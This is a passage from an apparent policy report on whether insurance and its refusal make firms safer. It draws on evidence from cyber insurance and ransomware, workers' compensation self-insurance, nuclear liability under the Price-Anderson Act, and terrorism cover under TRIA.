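Insurers also struggled to judge their customers' defenses. Most relied on questionnaires, with questions such as whether a company encrypts its data or uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. A company can truthfully answer yes and still have an old account that needs only a password. Because of such problems, Schwarcz and Wolff say, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so companies that spent more on security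 saved little on insurance.

Early cyber insurers had checked customers' security more carefully. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security an outside body had audited and certified. In 2000, one insurer estimated that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar on helping customers prevent losses. Then more insurers entered the market and prices fell. Woods and Wolff explain that customers chose the insurers with the shortest questionnaires and fewest requirements, and most insurers gave up the audits.

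Cyber insurance was very profitable, so insurers could be less careful and still make money. In 2018, the median American cyber insurer had a loss ratio (claims costs as a share of premiums) of 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. Many insurers also passed a fixed share of their premiums and claims to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. By January 2021 they were passing on 46% of cyber premiums. An insurer that does this saves only about half of each claim it prevents, but may have to pay for all the prevention itself.

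A single large attack could also hit many insured companies at once, because so many depend on the same operating systems and cloud providers. Many insurers excluded attacks by governments and attacks on critical infrastructure, and limited how much cover they sold. The retailer Target had only been able to buy $100 million of cover before thieves stole its customers' card details in 2013, and some insurers had refused to sell it more. These exclusions and limits left the worst outcomes largely uninsured, so insurers had less reason to prevent them.

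Finally, efforts to limit legal costs could make it harder to learn how to prevent the next attack. Lawsuits were often the largest cost of a breach, so many insurers had lawyers direct the response. The lawyers sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. This left gaps even in insurers' own claims data, as Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

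These points make a strong case that insurers did little to improve security before about 2018. Josephine Wolff helped write both of the main accounts, so they are not fully independent. But insurers' own filings support the criticism of their data and prices, and CSIS agrees that the market matured over about twenty years without developing a reliable way to verify customers' security controls.

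Trout defends insurers' record on pricing the market as a whole. NotPetya cost them about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio for 2017 was only 32.4%. Trout blames the higher losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly on the pandemic, when millions of people began working from home on poorly protected systems. That may explain part of the increase, but loss ratios had already risen at most large cyber insurers in 2019. Trout also accepts that insurers can get total premiums right without pricing each customer correctly.

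### Ransomware makes insurers choosier

Data thieves had mostly attacked large organizations with millions of customer records, but ransomware gangs could make money from almost any company that needed its files. Their demands rose quickly after 2018. Woods and Wolff put the median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers at 23.4% in 2018 and 76.9% in 2021. AIG's reached 130.6%, so its claims cost more than it collected in premiums.

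Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some also refused to insure companies that did not have multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack.

Requiring a security measure as a condition of coverage can influence a company much more than offering a discount for it. Romanosky and colleagues describe typical cyber premiums of $10,000 to $25,000 a year. If a company pays $20,000, a 20% discount saves it only $4,000, which may be far less than a new security system costs. But if a large customer requires the company to carry cyber insurance, losing the policy could mean losing the whole contract. The insurer can require the system without knowing exactly how much it reduces risk, as long as it knows the system is worth having.

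Insurers still found it difficult to check their customers' security. Some began to scan customers' networks from the internet, which can reveal exposed machines and outdated software without a questionnaire. Others partnered with cloud companies that could see directly whether a customer had turned on multi-factor authentication.

Security companies had a similar advantage when they started offering warranties in 2014. Their products already monitored customers' computers, and their warranties had stricter conditions than ordinary cyber policies. One required staff training and simulated phishing attacks, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. But many warranties covered very little despite their strict conditions. Several promised $1 million but paid only $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer would need 1,000 infected machines to collect the full amount.

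*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber insurers could have limited the damage from ransomware if they had agreed on minimum controls earlier. This is plausible, but insurers were competing for customers and making good profits at the time. An insurer that insisted on expensive controls in 2017 would probably have lost business to one that didn't.

### Did the new requirements reduce losses?

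The most impressive reported result comes from a technology-based insurer that scanned its customers' networks and warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were exploiting. Its ransomware claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020. Such a fast drop suggests that specific warnings can work, but with only six months of results and no comparison group, it could also reflect a temporary change in the gangs' activity.

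Across the market, loss ratios fell after insurers tightened their requirements. Nine of 13 large insurers with figures for both years had a lower loss ratio in 2022 than in 2021. But a loss ratio can fall because claims fall or because premiums rise. Multiplying each insurer's premiums by its loss ratio gives a rough estimate of its claims.

| 13 large US cyber insurers combined | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
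|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $3.16 billion | $4.23 billion | +34% |
| Estimated claims | $2.10 billion | $2.23 billion | +6% |
| Loss ratio | 66% | 53% | −14 percentage points |

On this estimate, the combined loss ratio improved because premiums grew much faster than claims, not because claims fell. Security may still have improved, since claims per customer could have fallen if much of the growth in premiums came from new customers rather than higher prices. Woods and Wolff also point out that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted some ransomware gangs in 2022. Loss ratios are therefore poor evidence of whether customers are safer, though they help show whether insurers are making money.

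Oyima-Antseleve compared companies more directly, using daily SecurityScorecard data on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, from October 2022 to October 2023. Insurers had been tightening their requirements for about two years by then, but companies with cyber insurance still tended to have weaker security and were more likely to suffer attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that insurance was replacing spending on defenses.

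This is a reason not to assume that the new conditions solved the problem, but it doesn't show that insurance made the companies careless. Companies that know they are vulnerable have more reason to buy cover, and the paper acknowledges the possibility of this effect, called adverse selection. SecurityScorecard also measures what is visible from outside, such as unpatched software and exposed network connections. None of its ten categories directly measures multi-factor authentication, so the grades could miss the improvement insurers were demanding most.

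Survey evidence is more favorable. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Provides Both Carrot and Stick for Cyber Security* (2024) describes a 2024 Sophos survey of companies with 100 to 5,000 employees, which linked investment in defenses to lower premiums. ITPro's *Want cheaper cyber insurance?* reports another survey in which companies also said that better security had earned them better prices. These answers suggest that θ is above zero, at least for some customers. But Sophos sells security products, and a company that invests in security and later pays less may simply be benefiting from a general fall in prices.

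The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, says the evidence suggests that cyber insurers influence their customers' security. It also cites a global study in which 92% of reported losses fell within the customer's cover. That figure helps answer the complaint that cyber insurers never pay, but it doesn't measure how many attacks insurers prevent.

### Better at limiting damage than preventing it

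Cyber insurers may have done more to reduce the cost of attacks than to prevent them. When a customer reports an attack, most insurers provide a list of specialist firms that can investigate it and restore the customer's systems. Insurers negotiate lower prices with these firms and compare their work across many claims. A company that has never suffered a serious attack would struggle to choose a firm in an emergency.

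The economic model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* predicts that insurance usually reduces effort to prevent breaches but increases effort to deal with them afterwards. The insurer often pays for this later work, so it costs the company little.

Recent claims fit this pattern. In the first half of 2025, customers reported about as many claims as before, but their severity fell by more than half, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers continue to boost cybersecurity oversight and investment*. Better backups and faster responses would reduce severity, but so would gangs moving to smaller victims or victims refusing to pay. Insurers therefore can't be credited with the whole drop.

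Claims data doesn't show whose losses are falling, though. An insurer can lower its claims by restoring a hospital's computers quickly, which also helps patients, or by discouraging lawsuits over stolen data, which helps only the insurer and its customer.

### Do insured companies attract ransom demands?

Ransomware creates a kind of moral hazard that fuel tanks do not, because criminals can respond to a victim's insurance. Suppose a company would need $1 million to restore its systems without the attackers' help but can raise only $300,000, the most it could pay in ransom without insurance. If its policy covers both ransoms and restoration, the insurer may agree to a ransom of almost $1 million, because restoration would cost more. Attackers who know about the policy can therefore demand more than three times as much. Security companies report that attackers look for victims' policies when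 deciding what to demand.

Paying a ransom also harms other companies, because each large payment makes ransomware more profitable and helps fund the gang's next attack, which may be on a company with no insurance. Neither the insurer nor its customer has much reason to consider this when deciding whether to pay. An experienced negotiator supplied by the insurer might reduce the ransom, but would still be trying to get the best result for one victim.

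There is less reason to think that buying a policy makes a company more likely to be attacked. Oyima-Antseleve found more attacks among insured companies, but those companies were also easier to attack. A study that compared companies before and after they bought cyber insurance, and against uninsured companies, found no evidence that the purchase increased ransomware attacks. One likely reason is that gangs often choose victims by looking for weak defenses and learn about their insurance only after breaking in. If so, insurance affects the size of ransoms more than who gets attacked.

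Refusing to insure ransom payments could reduce harm even if it didn't make any company more careful, because gangs would earn less. It could also encourage companies to keep good backups, since they would have to pay any ransom themselves. But a company with neither backups nor cash might go out of business. Insurers could avoid much of this risk by excluding only the ransom and still paying for restoration, or by requiring tested backups before selling a policy.

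### What happened when prices fell

Cyber premiums and loss ratios have since returned to about their pre-pandemic levels, according to Trout. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost insurers an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, but it did not raise prices much.

Cheaper insurance could restart the competition that weakened security requirements before 2018. Trout and colleagues warn that underwriters lose influence over their customers when rivals offer lower prices and easier terms. They want reinsurers and regulators to press for minimum requirements during these periods, when individual insurers are least able to insist on them.

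There is little sign so far that companies have stopped caring about security. In a survey by the credit rating agency Moody's, 40% of respondents had linked their chief executive's pay to cybersecurity goals, up from 24% in 2023. About half planned to hire more security staff in the coming year. But companies may be doing this because they fear ransomware, regardless of what their insurers require. The fall in the severity of claims is also inconclusive, since weaker requirements might take several years to affect losses.

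Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told ITPro that some customers had moved their whole insurance budget into security controls and staff after insurers refused to pay their claims. Economists usually expect uninsured firms to respond this way. However, this is one executive's impression, and ImmuniWeb sells the kind of services these companies would be buying.

### Discounts, conditions and exclusions

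Weak pricing does less damage in cyber insurance than it would under full cover, because companies still bear most of the cost of an attack. Policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. Target's insurers paid $90 million, or 36%, of the $252 million that its 2013 breach initially cost.

In the earlier model, a solvent company with 28% cover has a stake of 0.72 + 0.28θ in each dollar of loss, or about 76 cents if θ is 0.16. Excluding cyber losses would raise this to a full dollar, giving the company more reason to invest in security. Even perfectly priced insurance could only match that incentive. Cyber insurance therefore offers little support for the idea that exclusions make solvent companies less careful by taking away discounts.

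Conditions are a stronger argument against exclusions, because they can change the behavior of companies that underestimate their risk. Suppose a company could buy a security system for $15,000 a year that reduces the annual chance of a $1 million breach from 5% to 2%. The system is worth buying because it saves an average of $30,000 a year. But if managers perceive only 40% of the risk, they think it saves $12,000 and don't buy it. With 28% of the loss insured and a θ of 0.16, the system appears to save them only about $10,000. If the insurer refuses to cover the company without the system, managers will buy it as long as they value the policy at about $5,000 a year more than its premium.

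Conditional refusal improves this company's security, but a blanket exclusion does not. Conditional refusal would make no difference to a company that understands its risk, because that company would buy the system anyway. It also wouldn't improve security if the condition were a written policy that nobody follows. Cyber insurers have had the most success with requirements that are fairly easy to describe and check, and less success judging the overall quality of a company's security.

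Insurers also needed claims to discover which requirements mattered. They made multi-factor authentication a common condition only after ransomware had cost them a lot of money. If they had excluded ransomware in 2018, they would have avoided most of those losses but had much less reason to learn how to prevent them.

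## Do firms that carry their own risk invest more in safety?

A company that loses its insurance carries the risk itself, whether or not it planned to. Many American employers choose to carry the risk of injuries to their workers, so economists can compare them with employers that buy insurance. Most comparisons favor the employers that carry their own risk. But these are mainly large, solvent companies that prepared for it, and a company that an insurer turns away may be small, poor and unprepared.

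### Planning for losses and going without

A company that plans to self-insure sets money aside in a reserve or a captive (an insurer it owns), while a company that simply has no insurance pays for an accident out of whatever money it has at the time. A self-insuring company may also keep only the first part of each loss by buying insurance with a large deductible. A captive can do the same by buying reinsurance.

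Suppose a manufacturer with $30 million of assets has a 2% chance each year of an explosion that would cost its neighbors $10 million. Its expected loss is $200,000 a year. A safety valve costing $60,000 a year would halve that chance and save $100,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. The table shows the plant manager's budget in a year without an explosion.

| Arrangement | Yearly budget without the valve | Yearly budget with the valve | Company's bill after an explosion |
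|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance, θ = 0.2 | $200,000 | $240,000 | Nothing |
| Going without | Nothing | $60,000 | $10 million |
| Reserve or captive that charges the plant for its own risk | $200,000 | $160,000 | $10 million, partly from money set aside |
| $2 million deductible with a reserve for it, and insurance above it at θ = 0.2 | $200,000 | $224,000 | $2 million |

The company has $10 million at stake whether or not it keeps a reserve, so a well-informed owner would buy the valve either way. But the valve saves the plant manager's budget $40,000 a year only if there is a reserve. Without one, it looks like a pure cost until something explodes, and by then the manager has probably left the job. In the earlier model, planning raises m, the share of its risk that the firm perceives.

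A reserve encourages safety spending only if each plant's charge depends on its own risk. If head office charges every plant the same $200,000, the valve again adds $60,000 to the plant's budget because, as with a flat insurance premium, installing it doesn't lower the charge. Planning for losses matters less when they are frequent. A chain of two hundred restaurants that pays injured diners every month will see the cost in its accounts even without a reserve.

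### Self-insured employers

The closest comparison between insured and self-insured firms comes from workers' compensation. Every state except Texas requires employers to buy this insurance or become officially self-insured, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Influential Features in the Workers' Compensation System* (2025).

Hunt and Dillender (2017), in *Workers' Compensation*, explain that an experience-rated premium blends the average cost for the workers' occupations with the employer's own claims. An employer's own claims count for more if it is larger, so θ rises with size. A self-insured employer pays all its claims, so it has the same financial stake as an insured employer with θ = 1. If financial incentives affect safety, self-insured employers should have fewer accidents.

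Firms that carry their own risk also have more reason to discourage workers from filing claims. Asfaw and Pana-Cryan (2010) therefore looked at deaths, which are hard to hide, in *The Impact of Self-insuring for Workers' Compensation on Worker Fatality Rates*. They used data from nearly every state between 1999 and 2005. Where self-insured employers' share of benefits paid was 10 percentage points higher, the death rate was 4.5% lower.

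This supports the theory, but it compares states, not firms. If the same relationship held between firms, self-insured employers would have about 36% fewer deaths than others. That looks too large, because many of the others were experience-rated. In the same model, the death rate is about 2.5 times as high in states that do not allow private insurers. Insurance is unlikely to explain all of that gap, so the model probably leaves out other differences between states, such as how much farming and mining they have.

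A raw comparison from Washington State suggests the opposite. *The Relative Burden of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses in Firefighters*, which covers 2006 to 2020, found higher claim rates at self-insured employers than at those in the state insurance fund for firefighters, police and all other workers. But self-insured fire departments tend to be larger and may answer different kinds of calls, so the gap is weak evidence of how careful they are.

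Comparisons between self-insured and insured employers have a selection problem. Employers with few accidents gain most from self-insuring, because they no longer help pay for other employers' accidents. Large employers, which may have better safety staff anyway, also self-insure more often than small ones. *Permanent Disability at Private, Self-Insured Firms* (Reville, Polich and colleagues, 2001) found that California workers with permanent injuries lost a smaller share of their earnings if their employer was self-insured, but the gap shrank after accounting for firm size, industry and previous pay.

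*Workers' Compensation Experience Rating and Return to Work* (Seabury, McLaren and colleagues, 2012) compared self-insured firms in California with other firms of similar size. Among firms with 1,001 to 5,000 employees, self-insured firms were 6.9% more likely to still employ an injured worker a year later. There was no clear difference among firms with 101 to 500 employees or more than 5,000. Injured workers from self-insured firms were also no more likely to have a job of some kind. Keeping injured workers in their jobs lowers the cost of an injury but does not prevent injuries.

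### What happens when the price of injuries changes

Studies that follow the same employers over time avoid much of the selection problem. California gives each experience-rated employer a score that compares its claims with those of similar employers. A score above 100% usually raises the premium. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, followed 14,757 employers whose scores rose by an average of 34 percentage points, from below 100% to above it. These employers' claims fell 3% more than those of other rated employers in the first year, and 8% more by the third. Claims for lost working time fell 11% more.

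A bad score often follows an unlucky year, and claims would drop afterwards even if the employer did nothing. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring changes from a later year that did not count toward the new score. This is good evidence that employers respond to their premiums, though the study comes from the insurance bureau that runs the scoring system. Medium-sized employers improved most, by 8% on average over the three years, while those with payrolls below $360,000 improved by only 2%.

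California also exempts its smallest employers from experience rating. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance*, estimated that including more of them would cut injuries and costs at those employers by 8% to 16%. The trade publication WorkCompCentral later put the reduction in losses at 6% to 9%.

Neuhauser and colleagues also checked whether insurers would reward safety at these employers without a rule that required it. A $10,000 claim raised a small employer's premium by about 16% under experience rating, but by only about 0.5% without it. For an employer paying $8,000 a year, the claim would add roughly $3,700 in premiums over the three years in which it counts under experience rating, compared with $120 without it. In the model, θ is about 0.37 with the rule and about 0.01 without it. An exempt employer that lost its cover would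 therefore have far more reason to prevent a $10,000 injury, if it had enough money to pay for one.

Large deductibles give insured employers some of the same incentive. Hunt and Dillender describe a 1999 study by Shields, Lu and Oswalt of claims in Texas. After employers switched to high-deductible policies, large claims for lost wages fell immediately and other claims fell later. Shields and colleagues thought the employers had quickly become stricter about claims but had taken longer to make their workplaces safer.

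### Safer work or fewer claims?

An employer can cut its costs by preventing injuries or by disputing claims, and most employers seem to do both. Hunt and Dillender report that Quebec manufacturers with experience rating put more into prevention staff and challenged more claims. When Ontario introduced experience rating in construction and forestry, deaths fell, which suggests the work became safer. But when Ontario strengthened the system in 2004, reported injuries fell most where employers could easily dispute them.

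After British Columbia introduced experience rating, which ties an employer's premiums to its past claims, short-term claims fell but long-term disability claims rose. Most of the cost of a long-term claim came after the period that counted toward the employer's premium, so employers may have saved money by letting serious cases become long-term ones. A self-insured employer has no such cutoff because it keeps paying for the claim. Hunt and Dillender conclude that experience rating appears to improve safety, but that researchers still struggle to separate this effect from changes in reporting.

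The largest reported improvement comes from Texas, where employers can leave the workers' compensation system. Most large employers that leave offer their own injury plans instead. In *Rejecting the Grand Bargain*, Morantz (2016) studied 15 large multistate companies and found that leaving the system was associated with a 47% fall in severe injuries such as fractures and amputations, which are hard to fake or dispute.

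Aggressive screening of claims could still explain some of this. Most private plans let a company reject a claim if the worker reported it late or broke a safety rule (Stanford News, 2016). Texas law also does not protect these workers from being fired for reporting an injury. A 1996 study by Richard Butler found no difference in death rates between Texas firms inside and outside the system.

Texas is also a poor test of how insurance affects safety. In *Opting out of Workers' Compensation*, Jinks, Kniesner and colleagues (2019) studied 25 large companies that had self-insured within the Texas system before leaving it, so they carried their own risk both before and after. Leaving changed what they owed injured workers, because they could now write their own benefit rules but workers could sue them for negligence. If Morantz's companies were similar, their 47% improvement came mainly from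 the new rules, not from giving up an insurer.

Overall, the evidence suggests that employers prevent more injuries when they pay more of the cost. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the better-designed estimates are closer to 10% than to 50%. Many of these estimates also come from changes in insured employers' premiums, so they support accurately priced insurance as much as self-insurance.

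### Why self-insurers have to prove their assets

Regulators rarely let a firm carry a dangerous risk just because it wants to. For example, large fuel companies had to pass stringent financial tests before they could carry their own tank risk, according to Yin and colleagues.

One reason is the judgment-proof problem, which is acute among small filling stations. The other is that a company with money available can start cleaning up a leak before anyone has won a case. Lawsuits over leaks depend on expert evidence about geology and disease, which courts can take a long time to weigh, and the fuel keeps spreading in the meantime.

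The test measures the owner's finances, not the condition of its tanks, so a rich company with rusting tanks could pass while a poor one with new tanks failed. This makes sense if the rich company will replace its tanks out of self-interest, but that depends on its managers understanding the risk. A financial test can also count the same money several times. The manufacturer with $30 million could pay for an explosion at any one of ten similar plants, but not for a faulty part that caused explosions at all ten.

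According to Yin and colleagues, companies that could have passed the test rarely self-insured where a state fund was available, because taxpayers bore most of the fund's cost, which made it a cheap way for companies to hand over their risk.

An exclusion moves risk back to companies without any test of this kind. An insurer that adds the same exclusion to a thousand policies leaves all of those customers self-insured for that risk, and has no reason to check which of them could pay for a loss.

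### Can a captive replace an outside insurer?

A captive has some advantages over paying for losses directly. It can charge each plant a yearly premium, which brings the cost of a rare accident into the plant's budget. Its staff see every claim in the group and may learn which precautions work. Because the loss stays within the group, a solvent group with a captive has as much reason to prevent accidents as one that pays directly.

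A captive insurer is not independent of its parent company. An outside insurer can avoid a loss by refusing to cover a dangerous plant, but a captive's refusal saves the group nothing because the parent pays for an accident either way. The captive's managers also work for the parent, and may not want to report that a profitable plant is unsafe. If the parent has underestimated a risk, its captive may well use the same figures and make the same mistake.

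A captive also doesn't create any new money. Suppose the earlier firm, with $40 million of assets and a possible $100 million accident, moves $10 million into a captive. It still has only $40 million to lose, so it has no more reason to be careful than before. If the captive then buys reinsurance for the other $90 million, the reinsurer becomes the outside judge of the firm and loses money if it misjudges. The firm's stake becomes $(10 + 90θ) million, where θ now describes the reinsurer's price, so the firm takes more care than it would uninsured only if θ is above one third.

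Trout would require some companies to buy insurance and would not let a pure captive, one that insures only its owner, satisfy the requirement. In the mutuals he favors, members pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to insist that the others meet good standards. The arguments for and against captives rest more on incentives than on accident records. Still, the case for an outside insurer is strong when the owner may misjudge its own risk, and weak when the losses are familiar and the owner could hire its own experts.

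### Which firms would refusal make more careful?

Refusing to insure a firm is most likely to improve its safety if the firm can pay for its own accidents and its premium barely changed with its accident record. A medium-sized company with regular, moderate losses is a good example, because it can pay the claims and they arrive often enough that managers can't ignore them.

The largest companies would change less, because many of them already pay for most of their losses. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason large employers in California responded less to a bad score than medium-sized ones. In theory, very small firms may gain the strongest incentive, because their premiums reflect so little of their own record. But one serious injury could cost more than they own, and they may have little money to spend on prevention.

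The response of a solvent firm that faces a rare disaster is harder to predict. If the firm sets up a reserve and charges each plant for its own risk, being refused insurance should make it more careful. If it sets nothing aside, its managers may do less about safety than when it was insured. The plant manager who looks only at this year's budget would buy the $60,000 valve if the insurer's θ were above 0.6, but not if the company went without insurance.

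Refusal also does little about harm that takes years to appear. Hunt and Dillender point out that even an employer whose premiums perfectly match its claims may neglect slow-developing diseases, because workers may have retired or changed jobs before they fall ill.

Finally, a firm has to know it is carrying the risk. If nobody at the firm has read the new endorsement, its managers still expect the insurer to pay and have no reason to become more careful until the insurer rejects a claim.

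## What followed when insurers refused nuclear and terrorism risks?

A reactor meltdown near a city could cost far more than the reactor's owner is worth. In the 1950s, American insurers would not take on that risk alone, and after September 2001 they stopped covering terrorism. Congress intervened both times, so the firms never had to carry the whole risk themselves. Their incentive to be careful depended on the terms Congress set.

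### How nuclear power got its insurance

When the American government opened nuclear power to private companies, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable liability cover, according to Trout. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for Congress, attributes insurers' reluctance to the possibility of catastrophic losses, the difficulty of predicting them, the small number of reactors, and the limited premiums that so few customers could pay.

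At that point, insurers' refusal was preventing nuclear accidents by keeping plants from being built. Congress wanted the plants, so in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act. Operators of large reactors had to buy the $60 million of private insurance then available. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped operators' liability at $560 million. Insurers provided the $60 million through pools in which each company took a small share of the risk at every plant, so one accident could not ruin any of them. These pools became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which is still the only pool that sells this cover.

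Insurers outside the pool still refuse to cover nuclear accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that all American property and liability policies exclude these accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. A blanket exclusion can therefore last for decades without leaving nuclear operators uninsured.

The federal guarantee shrank after 1975, when Congress made reactor owners share the cost of each other's accidents. If the damage exceeded one plant's insurance, every owner would later pay part of the excess, in what the law calls a retrospective premium. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the plant's insurance and the owners' premiums together passed $560 million, which effectively ended the guarantee for large reactors.

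### Who would pay for a meltdown today?

The NRC's current figures divide the cost of harm outside the plant as follows.

| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | ANI, under the site's own policy |
| Next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor |
| About $750 million more | The same owners, through a surcharge of up to $7.9 million per reactor |
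| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody in advance, though Congress has committed itself to considering further relief |

Victims might wait for some of this money, because owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

No American accident has gone beyond the first layer. The worst, a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. But the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, about twelve times the American limit.

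Suppose a company with one reactor caused a $200 billion accident. Beyond the premium it had already paid, it would owe about $166 million for harm to the public, less than 0.1% of the total. A company with one safely run reactor a thousand miles away would owe the same. The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Act has largely freed individual operators from liability for offsite damage.

The cap also weakens the incentive to make an accident less harmful. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (Legal Planet, 2016) complains that an owner would pay the same for a $20 billion accident as for a $200 billion one, so its liability gives it no reason to build farther from a city. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, cite a 1982 study of Indian Point, a plant 24 miles north of New York City, which estimated that a meltdown that released radiation could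 kill 64,000 people.

An accident can cost owners a lot on their own sites. The cleanup at Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurance pools paid. Owners therefore have a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, even with the cap, but a much weaker one to limit the harm if radiation escapes.

### Do nuclear premiums reward safety?

ANI's engineers inspect plants to help set premiums, and they recommend ways to make losses rarer and smaller, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Their findings help determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's base premium. Trout reports that this factor tends to be consistent with the NRC's assessments and with a safety index from the industry's own inspection body. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, also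 finds that nuclear premiums are related to measures of safety.

Heal and Kunreuther write that premiums do not reflect a plant's performance and do not rise after a failure forces it to shut down. This is true of the shared layer, where every reactor owes the same amount. For the first $500 million of coverage, the Engineering Rating Factor is fairly direct evidence against their claim.

Still, Heal and Kunreuther are probably right about the incentive, because the amounts are so small. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time would earn about $315 million a year if electricity sold for $40 per megawatt-hour. Doubling its premium would cost about a third of 1% of that revenue. ANI's layer, the first $500 million, is also only 0.25% of the loss from a $200 billion accident, so θ for the whole loss would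 be 0.0025 even if ANI priced that layer perfectly.

Insurers may have judged the overall danger better than the government did. Trout describes a 1981 study that found premiums implied one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The leading government study had estimated one per 20,000. When the NRC reviewed actual events in 1992, the insurers' figure was closer.

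That pessimism may partly reflect an extra charge for uncertainty. In a survey that Heal and Kunreuther describe, actuaries typically wanted five times as much to cover a risk when they were unsure of its probability, and ten times as much if all the losses would come at once. If the nuclear premiums included a tenfold markup, the insurers' estimate was one accident in 4,000 reactor-years, which is still five times the government's estimated rate.

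A separate insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), covers damage to the plant itself. It is a mutual owned by the power companies. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to pay for a cleanup, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of onsite cover at each site. Only NEIL sells this cover. The credit rating agency AM Best says NEIL has its own panel of nuclear engineers to help prevent losses. NEIL can also demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, though it never has. To make sure members could pay, it requires them to have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, which keeps out judgment-proof firms. Onsite damage was by far the larger loss at Three Mile Island, so NEIL has more reason than ANI to insist on prevention.

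Insurers can also influence a plant before it is built. In an interview with an ANI engineer, the insurance broker WTW (2026) said that insurers' engineering review "quietly determines whether projects move forward". WTW sells advice on passing such reviews, but the claim is plausible because a reactor cannot operate without the required cover. If ANI refused cover and listed the faults to fix, this conditional refusal would put strong pressure on the developer to fix them.

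### An industry that inspects itself

After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its reports are private and highly critical, and the companies' chief executives take part, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by 2010. This figure measures reliability, which a plant could improve without becoming much safer, although well-run plants do break down less often.

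Insurance may have helped create INPO. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that the accident made owners realize they were insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would now find it almost impossible to get cover. The logic is sound, because in a scheme of 95 reactors with similar risks, a company with one reactor is 94 times as likely to pay for somebody else's accident as for its own.

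However, each reactor owed only about $5 million at the time, if 80 reactors and about $160 million of private insurance were enough to reach $560 million. The owners had more to fear from public opinion and regulators, since one accident had already halted nuclear construction. Their shared reputation therefore explains INPO better than shared insurance does, although today's $158 million per reactor gives them another reason to support it.

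None of this evidence isolates insurers' contribution to safety. The NRC introduced new rules after Three Mile Island, the attacks of September 2001 and Fukushima, and the same plants answered to ANI, NEIL and INPO throughout. There were no uninsured reactors to compare them with. ANI's ratings agree with other inspectors' ratings, which suggests that ANI can recognize a well-run plant, but it may have done little to improve how the plant is run. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written soon after INPO began, proposed a real test by abolishing both the NRC and Price-Anderson and letting insurers set the standards. Congress has instead extended Price-Anderson to 2065.

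### Terrorism cover disappears

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies usually covered terrorism implicitly. According to Heal and Kunreuther, the 1993 World Trade Center bombing cost insurers $725 million, but they still saw no need to price terrorism risk.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Trout reports that the premium for each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. The high price reflected insurers' alarm about terrorism in general, and the airport could probably have done little to lower it, so it did not necessarily reward prevention.

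Without the cover that lenders required, reconstruction in New York stalled and property sales were delayed. Stadiums could not find cover either, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support of Bipartisan Bill* (2026). As with nuclear power in the 1950s, insurers' refusal mainly reduced activity.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the losses pass a threshold, the government pays part of each insurer's claims above a deductible. The government has never had to pay (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*), but Congress keeps renewing the program. On December 8, 2026, the House passed an extension to 2034 that the Senate had already approved, and sent it to the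 president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

Insurers say they could not cover terrorism without the program. Jimi Grande, who lobbies for mutual insurers, said after the vote that no insurer can model terrorists' behavior on its own. Insurers benefit from the program, so they have a reason to defend it. Companies now sell models of terrorism risk, and Trout finds some evidence that premiums differ between industries, so private pricing is at least partly possible. But underwriters have little confidence in the models. Heal and Kunreuther, who do not sell insurance, also conclude that private insurers handle terrorism badly.

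### A backstop with no premium

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for TRIA's protection. After an attack it can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, but the size of the surcharge would not depend on how well each one had protected its buildings.

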